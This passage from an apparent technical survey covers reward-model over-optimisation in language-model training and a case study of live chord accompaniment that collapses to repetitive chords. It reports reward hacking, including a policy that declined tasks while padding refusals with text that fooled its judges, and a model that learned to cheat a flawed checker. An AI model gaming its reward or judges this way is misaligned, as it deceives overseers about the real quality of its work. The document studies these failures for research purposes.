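Larger proxy reward models could be optimised further before quality fell. For best-of-*n*, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* worked for every size, and only *b* fell as the reward model grew. In the formula, a lower *b* makes the peak higher and moves it further out.

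More preference data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times reduced it to 0.684 and did not improve gold reward, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Larger reward models did not pass the threshold much earlier, although Gao and colleagues mention that this contradicts some of their other internal findings.

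A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Because the comparison covers only two policy sizes, it is weak evidence that a more capable policy does not exploit a reward model faster.

### Preference data as a separate budget

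Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues give a theoretical one. They treat the number of comparisons *M* and the permitted KL divergence *K* as separate budgets, and the gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment with newer models. A Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters served as proxies. The researchers trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any number of samples.

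For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for the square root of *M* and 57% for a straight line in *M*. Log *M* explained 99.0%, so the data for this proxy support slow, logarithmic growth but don't establish that the square root of log *M* is the right form. The evidence for that form is stronger for the two larger proxies, at least with noise-free labels. When noise changed a third of the labels, the fit for the smallest proxy still explained about 95% of the variation.

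On the fitted curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons gives half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. But the experiment always used 300 comparisons per prompt and increased *M* by adding prompts, so 600 comparisons covered just two prompts. It doesn't show the effect of collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

The formula describes the height of the peak in quality but not the fall after it. The theoretical construction that attains the predicted growth uses a proxy equal to the average true quality given the preference data, and optimising that proxy further cannot lower expected quality. Real proxies are worse, so divergence has to be limited. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-*n* and a direct reweighting of sampled answers that imitates the optimum under a KL penalty. They did not train a policy, and they name policy training and human preferences as the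 next tests.

A developer can also divide the data budget into stages, each time collecting new labels on the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model. If the coefficients stay the same at each stage and the distances *d* add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into *k* equal stages raises the final gold reward by *b d* log *k*. Each doubling of the number of stages then adds the same amount, so each further retraining adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but that the gains diminish.

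Retraining a reward model doesn't necessarily delay over-optimisation the next time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updating the proxy reward model restored its agreement with expert judgement, but when the proxy produced only a number, the policy over-optimised it again within 200 steps in every round. A proxy trained on more of the expert feedback than just the score was more resistant to over-optimisation.

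### Why KL divergence cannot compare algorithms

PPO moved much further from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-*n* did before reaching the same gold reward, and also before over-optimising. Best-of-*n* stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows roughly with log *n*. Each PPO update starts from the policy produced by the last one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing the proxy or gold score.

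A peak at 6 nats for best-of-*n* therefore can't be used to predict where PPO will peak. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO had the larger gap between the two scores early on but eventually reached a higher gold reward. KL divergence is still useful for comparing runs that use the same algorithm and settings.

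The unit of a reported KL divergence also needs checking. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on legal reasoning, reports that accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45 while the logged KL divergence rose from 0.0009 to 0.007. If these values were in nats per answer, then by the inequality that Aouad and colleagues use, accuracy could differ from the reference model's by at most 6 percentage points. The logged values are more likely averages per token, which add up to far more over a long answer. Chance may also have contributed to the fall, since the test had only 84 questions.

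### What a KL penalty adds

Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had diverged from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but stopping an unpenalised run at that divergence would have given the same gold reward. At any given divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the proxy overstated their quality by more. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

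Gao and colleagues warn that their findings on the penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, and that they mostly used default values for PPO. PPO's limit on each update also slows the overall drift, and it seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, though they did not know why.

Later experiments do find benefits. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares training without a penalty, training with a KL penalty, and its own method, gradient regularisation, which steers training towards policies whose reward barely changes when the weights change slightly. The table shows three of the paper's settings, all with Qwen 2.5 models. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

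| Source of the reward | Measure of quality | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (3B policy) | Win rate against reference answers | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge (1.5B policy) | Correct answers on GSM8K | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Check of answer and format (0.5B policy) | Correct answers on GSM8K | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

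The middle row shows the clearest benefit from a KL penalty: the policy improved by 18 points with one, but lost almost all its ability to solve the problems without it. In the last row, where a program compared the answer with the known solution, the result was 8 points lower with the penalty. A KL penalty limits both good and bad changes to the policy, so it is most useful when the reward is easy to exploit.

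The first row is also some evidence against the claim that a penalty amounts to early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped all of these runs early, based on the win rate during training, and the run with the KL penalty still finished almost 9 points ahead of the one without. They did only one set of runs at that model size. They repeated the whole procedure three times with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and the win rates were 27.6% with the penalty and 21.7% without it.

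They also tried resetting the reference model to the current policy at regular intervals. Each round, if run to its optimum, multiplies the reference probabilities by *e*<sup>R/β</sup>, up to a constant, so *i* rounds multiply them by *e*<sup>iR/β</sup>, which gives the same optimum as a single run with penalty weight β/*i*. But in a summarisation task with a gold reward model, no fixed weight matched the resets, so the path of training evidently matters as well as the optimum. A model with 1 billion parameters won 78.1% of comparisons with the reference summaries when trained with resets, against 62.2% with an ordinary penalty. In the setting of the table's first row, however, resets scored 49.2%, below the ordinary penalty.

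*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β on a similar summarisation task and found that larger values kept the policy close to the reference model but reduced exploration. The paper's own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable, reached a higher peak gold reward at a moderate divergence. In one case in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already making an exploit rarer by itself. Raising β to 0.3 pulled the policy back towards its starting behaviour and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

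### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO might seem immune, since it trains no separate reward model and samples no new outputs during training. But the formula for the optimal policy also works in reverse. Any policy is the optimum for some reward, which, apart from a constant for each prompt, is

$$\hat R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}$$

In DPO, the policy itself defines an implicit reward, and training adjusts the policy until this reward ranks the preferred output of each pair above the rejected one. The implicit reward can be wrong about outputs that the pairs do not cover.

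Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the same 92,000 pairs of summaries, with seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the data set. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, as in the experiments with separate reward models. In many of the runs with the 6.9-billion-parameter model, quality peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the training data and then declined.

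IPO over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and the largest was the most robust to over-optimisation. This fits the earlier result that larger reward models can be optimised further before quality falls, because under DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d*, which is the form of their best-of-*n* formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula did. These data therefore confirm the rise and fall but do not favour either formula.

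Longer summaries were an obvious possible cause of the over-optimisation, since DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for length in its data. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This changed the relation between win rate and divergence, but over-optimisation remained and may have worsened. At low divergence, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. Length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in runs with a tighter limit on divergence. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that models with little capacity rely on simple features. Correcting for length still leaves other such features to exploit.

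They trace the problem to preference data that leave too much undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives equal probability, and the data contain two judgements, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B therefore minimises the loss, but so does one that gives each of them 1% and puts 98% on C, which nobody has rated. In a small simulation with one preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

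The usual training statistics do not show when further optimisation is lowering quality. Rafailov and colleagues found that, for DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the quality of the summaries. IPO showed a weak correlation, which disappeared when they compared models of the same size.

### Newer models and other curve shapes

The rise and fall also occurs with more recent models and other kinds of reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then trained three policies against each of these judges with GRPO. When the judges gave a score directly, without reasoning, most policies eventually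 earned the maximum of 9 from the judge they were trained against, and by the end of training every policy showed severe reward hacking when scored by the gold judge. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria an answer should meet. On medical questions from outside the training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

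Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. If a proxy adds the same constant to every output's true quality, its scores are wrong but it still ranks outputs correctly, so best-of-*n* sampling can never over-optimise it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives this example and cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select or reweight outputs without training. In that analysis, true quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. A developer therefore can't assume from the first few measurements that quality will later rise or fall.

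### What a gold reward model can establish about human judgement

These experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data. Gao and colleagues point out that their design leaves out a second source of error, the mismatch between the labels and what people want. The gold model and proxies were also all built on GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not carry over to real raters. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate the same kind of answer, optimisation can produce more of it while the gold score keeps rising.

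Liu and colleagues observed this in policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring and had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning. The policies earned high scores from both the training judge and the gold judge. The researchers read 100 outputs from one such policy and found that it consistently declined the task and surrounded its refusal with text that led the judges to score it highly. The score curves alone did not reveal this. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1 in a separate benchmark with different prompts and a different scoring method, where the policy beat its baseline in about 90% of creative writing comparisons.

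Close agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not show whether a judge could be exploited. The reasoning judge used to train that policy scored 85.9 for agreement, where 100 is perfect. A larger judge without reasoning scored 87.8, yet training against it produced the usual visible decline. So did training against reasoning judges that had not learned from the gold judge's reasoning. One plausible explanation is that the judge that copied the gold judge's reasoning also copied its weaknesses, so the policy learned to exploit both judges at once.

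The general pattern of decline also appears outside the original design, so it is not an artefact of using a model as the standard. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiment, which measured quality by whether answers were correct, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Rafailov and colleagues trained on human preferences and used GPT-4 only to judge the results, so their judge had not supplied the labels.

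The position of the peak does not carry over to human ratings in the same way. Shared blind spots and the noise-free labels that Gao and colleagues used throughout both make a gold curve look better than human ratings would. The gold model could also score some outputs lower than people would, because heavily optimised outputs are unlike those it learned from. Gao and colleagues published no human-rated curve for their 2022 experiments, so it is unclear which error was larger. A peak at a certain number of nats under a gold reward model is a reason to save and compare checkpoints around that point, but only human ratings, or a measure with different weaknesses, can show whether quality had already started to fall.

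## Live musical accompaniment that collapses to a few chords

A gold reward combines all aspects of quality into one number. In live musical accompaniment, researchers can measure harmony and variety separately, and training on a harmony score can improve harmony at the expense of variety. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, their live accompaniment system produced chords that fitted the melody better but varied much less. Adding a second reward restored much of the variety.

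### Choosing a chord before the note arrives

The policy has to choose each chord before the musician plays the note it accompanies. This favours repetition even when the harmony score is exactly right. Suppose the next note will fit only one chord, which is C major with probability 0.5, F major with probability 0.3 and G major with probability 0.2. A player who knew the note could match it every time and would use all three chords. Without knowing it, a player who always chooses C major matches the note 50% of the time, while one who chooses chords at random with those same probabilities matches it only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²).

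A single chord can also score reasonably well on harmony over a whole song. Wu and colleagues measure harmony by the note-in-chord ratio, which is how often the chord contains the melody note, counting only frames that have one. A three-note chord from the right key contains three of the key's seven notes, so holding it throughout gives 3/7, or 0.43, if the melody uses all seven equally, and more if the melody favours the chord's notes. Their best policy reaches about 0.50.

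ReaLchords, the 2024 system, often stayed silent for the first few beats, a cautious habit that is not necessarily a fault. Wu and colleagues attribute it to a trade-off between the penalty for silence and the low reward for a bad guess, and note that human improvisers also wait when they play with someone unfamiliar.

### Why safe chords score well

The coherence reward in the 2025 system averages the scores of eight networks, four contrastive and four discriminative. The contrastive networks encode the melody and chords separately and compare the encodings, which mainly captures whether the parts fit overall. The discriminative networks process both parts together, so they can compare their timing in more detail. In 2024, Wu and colleagues trained policies on one type of reward at a time. The contrastive reward gave better harmony and the discriminative reward gave better timing on average,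 but timing varied widely between runs with the discriminative reward.

Even a perfect discriminative network would give a plain accompaniment a high score. A classifier trained on equal numbers of two kinds of example does best, by a standard result that Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, also use, when it returns the probability of the input under the first kind divided by the sum of its probabilities under both. For true and mismatched pairs of melody *x* and chords *y*, that is

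$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)+p(y)}$$

where *p(y)* is how common the chords are across all songs. Wu and colleagues transpose songs at random, which spreads them roughly evenly over the 12 keys. Suppose a loop of two chords is equally common with every melody in one key and never occurs with melodies in the other 11. It is then 12 times as likely with a melody in its own key as in the collection overall, and the perfect network scores it at 12/13, or 0.92. Real keys share chords, so the true figure would be lower, but most of the reward comes from being in the right key. A more inventive accompaniment could gain at most another 0.08.

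Even the mismatched pairs contain chords from real songs, so the networks' training data includes no progressions that a songwriter would never use. Wu and colleagues also added rhythm-only versions of the networks to reduce a bias from the transposition, but these ignore pitch and so cannot measure variety in the choice of chords.

The actual networks also make mistakes. On test songs, the full discriminative networks accepted about 88% of the true pairs, and about 86% of the pairs they accepted were true. If the test contained equal numbers of true and mismatched pairs, as the 2024 test did, they accepted about one mismatched pair in seven.

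Rule-based penalties catch some of what the networks miss. In 2024, Wu and colleagues found that ReaLchords was silent in 4.9% of frames with all its penalties and in 26.5% without the penalties for silence and repetition. Real songs were silent in 2.8% of frames. But a rule penalises only the behaviour it describes, so a policy that alternates between two chords never incurs the 2025 penalty for repeating one chord.

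### Harmony and variety on the test set

Signs of the problem appeared in 2024, when Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of chord lengths, which is higher when durations vary more. It was 2.19 nats in real songs, 2.21 in the pretrained supervised live model before reinforcement learning, and 1.35 in ReaLchords, which tended to hold chords for two or four beats. They described this as a preference for "safer" progressions.

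Most of the gain in harmony came without the coherence reward. A version trained only to imitate the reference model, with the rule penalties but no coherence networks, raised the note-in-chord ratio from 37.0% to 46.4%. Its chord-length entropy was 1.80 nats, close to the reference model's 1.90. Adding the coherence reward, as ReaLchords does, raised the ratio further to 48.2% but lowered the entropy by 0.45 nats.

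The 2025 study measures diversity with the Vendi Score, an estimate of the effective number of distinct progressions in a set. It compares the supervised model, a reproduction of ReaLchords, and a new method, generative adversarial post-training (GAPT), which adds an adversarial reward for realistic chords. The table also includes versions without that reward and versions trained with GRPO instead of PPO. The unseen songs come from Wikifonia, a collection that Wu and colleagues kept out of the chord policies' training data. Diversity scores can be compared only within a column.

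| System | Harmony, test set | Diversity, test set | Harmony, unseen songs | Diversity, unseen songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without adversarial reward | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| GRPO without adversarial reward | 0.459 | 16.9 | 0.443 | 7.0 |
| GRPO with adversarial reward | 0.478 | 26.6 | 0.461 | 11.6 |
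| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

Comparing GAPT with and without its adversarial reward best isolates that reward's effect, because nothing else differs. ReaLchords has no adversarial reward either, but it also lacks the entropy bonus and was trained on only one of the three song collections. Without the adversarial reward, GAPT's output is about a quarter less diverse than real songs, even with the entropy bonus and the KL penalty. The GRPO version lost more diversity than the PPO version, so the collapse isn't specific to PPO.

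Wu and colleagues repeated the PPO comparison with three random seeds. Test-set diversity averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 1.5) with the adversarial reward and 20.9 (standard deviation 1.1) without it. On these averages, the adversarial reward closed about two thirds of the gap to real songs. Harmony averaged 0.497 with the adversarial reward and 0.477 without it, but the scores with it had a standard deviation of 0.017. Three seeds are too few to show that the adversarial reward improves harmony, though there is no sign that it makes harmony worse.

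More diversity is not always better. On unseen songs, the supervised model scored 16.4 against 11.0 for the real chords, and its chords contained the melody note in only 36% of frames. Much of its variety consisted of chords that did not fit. The useful target is the diversity of real songs, together with good harmony, and GAPT came close to it on both sets while its harmony stayed far below that of real songs. (The composers of those songs, unlike the live policies, knew the whole melody.)

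The diversity measure is also flawed because Wu and colleagues compared progressions using the chord encoder from one of the contrastive reward networks. Training rewards the policy for chords that the encoder places closer to the melody's code, so the policy can change the measured diversity without an equal change in what a listener hears. Two progressions that sound different also count as similar if the encoder ignores the difference. Both versions of GAPT trained against the same encoder, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but the encoder is still not an independent measure. The study's map of outputs, on which GAPT covers a wider area, uses the same encoder, so it adds no independent support.

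Wu and colleagues also counted the distinct notes in each chord, a measure that does not depend on the encoder. They wanted to check that the policies were not choosing dense chords, which match the melody more often because they contain more notes. Chords averaged 3.28 notes in the test songs, 3.18 for GAPT, 3.01 for ReaLchords and 3.00 for GAPT without the adversarial reward. The last two averages suggest that those policies played almost nothing but plain three-note chords. The loss of variety is therefore probably real, although this count measures only one aspect of it.

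### A reward that falls as a progression becomes more common

The adversarial reward comes from a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability *D(y)* that a chord sequence *y* comes from a real song and not from the policy. It adds

$$R_{\text{adv}}(y)=-\log\left(1-D(y)\right)$$

to the total reward. A sequence with *D* = 0.1 earns 0.1, one with *D* = 0.5 earns 0.7, and one with *D* = 0.9 earns 2.3. The approach comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other.

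The discriminator's negative examples are the policy's own recent outputs, whereas the coherence networks learned from real chords in the wrong songs. By the same formula for a perfect classifier, an ideal discriminator returns

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_{\text{data}}(y)+\pi(y)}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad R_{\text{adv}}(y)=\log\left(1+\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)$$

where π(*y*) is how often the policy plays the sequence across all melodies. Suppose 2% of real songs use a certain progression. If the policy also uses it 2% of the time, the adversarial reward is ln 2, or 0.69. If the policy uses it half the time, the reward falls to 0.04, and if the policy uses it only 0.5% of the time, the reward rises to 1.6. A fixed reward for single outputs cannot favour variety in this way.

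With an ideal discriminator, the average adversarial reward is highest when the policy matches the data exactly. The logarithm is concave, so the average of log(1 + *p*<sub>data</sub>/π) over the policy's outputs is at most log(1 + the average of *p*<sub>data</sub>/π). That average ratio is at most 1, so the maximum average reward is ln 2.

The adversarial reward also discourages collapse much more strongly than this system's KL penalty. If a policy keeps only one of ten equally common styles, its average adversarial reward under the ideal formula drops from 0.69 to ln 1.1, or 0.10. The same collapse produces a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, which lowers the objective by only 0.002 at a β of 0.001. Wu and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is insufficient in their setting, but they report results only for this weight, and a stronger penalty might have preserved more variety.

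A discriminator that keeps changing makes the reward unstable, and one that learns too fast can reject everything the policy plays, which gives the policy little to learn from. Wu and colleagues therefore train the discriminator in two phases. During the first 200 policy updates, they update it once for every five policy updates. After that, they update it only when the adversarial reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1.0.

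A reward of 1.0 corresponds to *D* = 0.63, while a discriminator that cannot tell the two sources apart returns 0.5 and gives a reward of 0.69. So in the second phase, the policy first has to raise a frozen discriminator's output above 0.5, and the discriminator then learns from the outputs it misclassified. The discriminator was updated 40 times in the first phase and 27 times during the remaining 800 policy updates. Wu and colleagues also trained it towards targets slightly short of complete certainty, to reduce overfitting.

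Training worked better when the discriminator saw only the chords. Adding the melody lowered test-set diversity from 26.6 to 23.5 and harmony from 0.497 to 0.467. Wu and colleagues suspect that the melody made it easier to memorise particular songs, which would weaken the signal for new ones.

There are also several ways to compute the reward from *D*. On simulated control tasks, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) found that −log(1 − *D*) worked better than an alternative when the examples came from people, but worse when they came from another trained policy. Damani and colleagues use *D* itself as the reward in text and code. *D* cannot exceed 1, whereas −log(1 − *D*) has no upper limit, so a few overrated outputs can dominate an update.

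The adversarial reward increased variety without a measurable loss of harmony, which suggests that the coherence reward did not require the policy to be repetitive. The coherence reward gave the policy too little incentive to produce more varied accompaniments that fitted equally well. The discriminator added information about how often real songs use each kind of progression.

It is weaker evidence on whether the coherence networks actively overrated repetitive chords, because a discriminator penalises any habit that distinguishes the policy from the data, whether or not a scorer's mistake caused it. Damani and colleagues found that a discriminator helped with both kinds of problem. In story writing, where the problem was sameness, it made a language model's stories more varied and more like human ones. In a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker, the model learned to cheat under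 ordinary training, while training with the discriminator raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with very little cheating.

### Reward weights and invalid sequences

Wu and colleagues also tried unequal weights for coherence, rules and realism, with these results on the test set:

| Change to the reward | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Coherence weight doubled | 0.494 | 26.7 |
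| Rule weight doubled | 0.475 | 25.7 |
| Adversarial weight doubled | 0.456 | 26.3 |
| Only the rule against invalid output kept | 0.488 | 25.1 |
| All rules removed | Invalid output | Invalid output |

Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between seeds. The clearest is that harmony gets worse when the adversarial weight doubles. This fits the fact that the discriminator has no access to the melody, so a policy that follows the discriminator too closely plays realistic chords that suit the melody less well.

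Removing all the rules had a much larger effect. The policy produced sequences that broke the token format, for example by continuing a chord it had not started. Harmony and diversity scores are meaningless for such output, so Wu and colleagues left them out. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed the problem.

This failure occurred even with the adversarial reward switched on. Every real song follows the format, so a good discriminator should have easily recognised the broken sequences, but the discriminator's signal did not stop the policy from producing them. A program can check the format exactly, and the discriminator was a poor substitute for that check. Wu and colleagues had seen similar invalid sequences in 2024 when they trained on the coherence rewards without a KL penalty.

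### Playing with a partner who adapts

A fixed test melody doesn't respond to the policy's chords. To add some interaction, Wu and colleagues trained a second policy to improvise melodies and had it play with each chord system. With this partner, GAPT scored 0.648 on harmony and 12.9 on diversity, compared with 0.540 and 5.7 without the adversarial reward. The supervised model scored highest, at 0.650 and 18.1. Wu and colleagues explain that the supervised model has less need to recover from mistakes when its partner is trained to accommodate it. The supervised model lost this advantage with human partners.

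Twelve experienced musicians took part in the user study, most of whom had played an instrument for more than ten years. They used a live system adapted from *ReaLJam* (2025), an interface for playing with the earlier chord models. The system planned chords four beats ahead, or three seconds at the study's tempo, to absorb network delays. Each musician played with three models, the supervised model, ReaLchords and GAPT, in varying order and without knowing which was which. With each model, they played a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords.

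They then rated on a five-point scale how well the harmony matched, how quickly the system adapted and how much control they felt they had. GAPT had the highest average on all three questions. Wu and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage over ReaLchords for speed and control (p < 0.05), but not for harmony. One musician found the harmony of ReaLchords fine but complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords", a pattern that the repetition penalty fails to catch.

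In recordings of these sessions, ReaLchords and GAPT had almost the same harmony score (0.462 and 0.467), but GAPT had higher diversity (11.8, compared with 9.8 for ReaLchords). The supervised model had a harmony score of 0.448 and the highest diversity, 12.5. The ratings are therefore consistent with musicians valuing variety, or the responsiveness that came with it, once the chords fitted well enough.

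However, the musicians did not play with the version of GAPT that lacks the adversarial reward. Unlike ReaLchords, GAPT also had an entropy bonus and more varied training data, and either could have made it more pleasant to play with. In simulations, those two changes without the adversarial reward left test-set diversity at the level of ReaLchords, which makes this explanation less likely, but diversity on test melodies does not measure a musician's sense of control. With only 12 participants and several comparisons, the ratings are encouraging evidence for GAPT as a whole and weaker evidence for its adversarial reward.

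### Whether the collapse is reward hacking

Wu and colleagues call the loss of diversity reward hacking, and their conference poster describes the policy as exploiting the reward with safe, trivial chords. There is a good case for the term if true quality means a musician's enjoyment. Musicians who play with the system want variety, and training raised the proxy reward for coherence in a way that made the system duller to play with.

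The coherence networks also make errors that a policy can exploit. These errors are the likeliest explanation for the invalid sequences, because the networks were trained only on well-formed songs and had no basis for scoring broken ones. They may also mis-score long stretches of one or two chords, if these are unusual enough in real songs.

On the other reading, the policy optimised its objective as specified. Korbak and colleagues treat collapse as distinct from a badly specified reward, though they accept that reward hacking can make collapse worse. The chord example at the start of this section shows how collapse can happen without any scoring error, because a player who doesn't know the next note gets the best expected harmony by repeating the most likely chord. The KL-penalised optimum keeps variety only if β is large enough relative to differences in reward, and here β was very small.

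*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reason why the effect may be stronger in live accompaniment. It considers rewards that only mark outputs as valid or invalid, and models that cannot represent the ideal distribution, which keeps all valid outputs in their original proportions. For these models, a small β makes the objective favor higher average reward over closeness to the original model. At a β of 0.001, the objective favors a policy with an average reward 0.01 higher unless its divergence from the original model is more than 10 nats larger. The chord rewards are not binary, but the limitation is similar because the reference model uses the whole melody, so no live policy can fully reproduce its choices.

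Several results support this second reading. The note-in-chord ratio, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.368 to 0.476 while diversity fell, so the coherence reward was not misleading about harmony. Doubling the weight of the coherence networks left GAPT's diversity unchanged, though it should have made the output more repetitive if the networks strongly overrated repetition. However, this was a modest change, and the adversarial reward was still in place. In 2024, Wu and colleagues also tried to reproduce an older method that rewards a policy for playing notes to which a supervised model assigns high probability. The resulting policies repeated a single chord, even with all the rule penalties. That reward used no coherence network, so collapse can happen without errors in such networks.

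The 2024 listening test helps explain how the omission went unnoticed. The coherence scores tracked ten musicians' preferences, but the clips were only eight seconds long. That is enough time to hear whether chords fit a melody, but too short for a two-chord loop to become tiresome. The test therefore supported the networks as measures of fit and gave little evidence about variety over a whole session.

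The same listeners preferred ReaLchords to the supervised model, so by their judgement of short clips there was no reward hacking in the sense of *Correlated Proxies*. A musician who improvises with ReaLchords for an hour might judge differently.

The evidence suggests that the collapse happened mainly because the reward omitted variety, rather than because the policy exploited an error in the reward. The invalid sequences, however, are a clear case of exploitation. A more direct test of the collapse would be to have the coherence networks score a song's real chords and the collapsed policy's chords for the same melody. If the repetitive version scored higher although musicians judged that it fitted the melody less well, the networks would be overrating it, and adding examples of repetitive chords to their training data should help. If the two versions scored about the same and fitted equally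 well, the networks would be measuring fit correctly, and the objective would need a separate term for variety.

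## Generated music trained on predicted ratings

A program cannot check whether people will enjoy a whole piece of music as directly as it can count how often a chord contains the melody note, so developers who want a music generator to please listeners need a reward that stands in for listeners' judgments. Early systems used hand-written rules. In *Sequence Tutor* (2017), Jaques and colleagues trained a generator with a KL penalty and rules from a theory of melodic composition, such as staying in key, playing and repeating motifs, and not repeating a note too often. Cideron and colleagues point out that such rules can be incomplete or contradictory, that developers have to balance them against each other, and that music theory only approximates what people like.

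### Three rewards in MusicRL

MusicRL replaced the rules with networks trained on people's judgements, and was the first large project to use listeners' votes this way. Cideron and colleagues started from MusicLM, a Google model that turns a text description into a clip, here of 30 seconds. They trained it with a KL penalty and a simpler relative of PPO, and tried three rewards: the preference network fitted to 300,000 user votes, the network that predicts ratings of acoustic quality, and text match. Text match is the cosine similarity between an existing network's embeddings of the prompt and the clip.

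Users' votes had little to do with text match. Users preferred the clip with the higher text match in only 51.6% of pairs, and the clip with the higher predicted acoustic quality in 53.3%. When Cideron and colleagues retrained the preference network without the prompt, its accuracy stayed at about 60%. When they gave it only three to five seconds of audio, which should be enough to judge acoustic quality, accuracy fell to 56%. The votes therefore also reflect something that takes longer to hear, which the researchers call musicality.

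### What an accuracy of 60% means

The researchers also agreed with the users' votes 60% of the time, which makes the network's accuracy look respectable but does not show how large the network's own error is.

The comparison with the researchers cannot show whether a network with 60% accuracy could do better. Suppose that on every pair, 72% of listeners prefer one clip and 28% prefer the other. Two random listeners then agree about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²), but a network that always picked the more popular clip would be right 72% of the time, so a network with 60% accuracy would be making many avoidable mistakes. Suppose instead that all listeners agree on a fifth of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two listeners again agree 60% of the time, but no network could be right more often than that. The comparison also uses only 156 pairs, so it has a margin of error of about 8 percentage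 points.

Accuracy also depends on how hard the pairs are. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, trained an open reward model for music on about 17,500 human comparisons from four sources. It was right on 91% of test pairs from one source and 67% from another. The easier pairs, from the first source, came from expert ratings of songs, and the researchers had dropped pairs whose average ratings were close. The model's accuracy was about 46% when it gave two clips almost the same score and about 97% when the scores were furthest apart.

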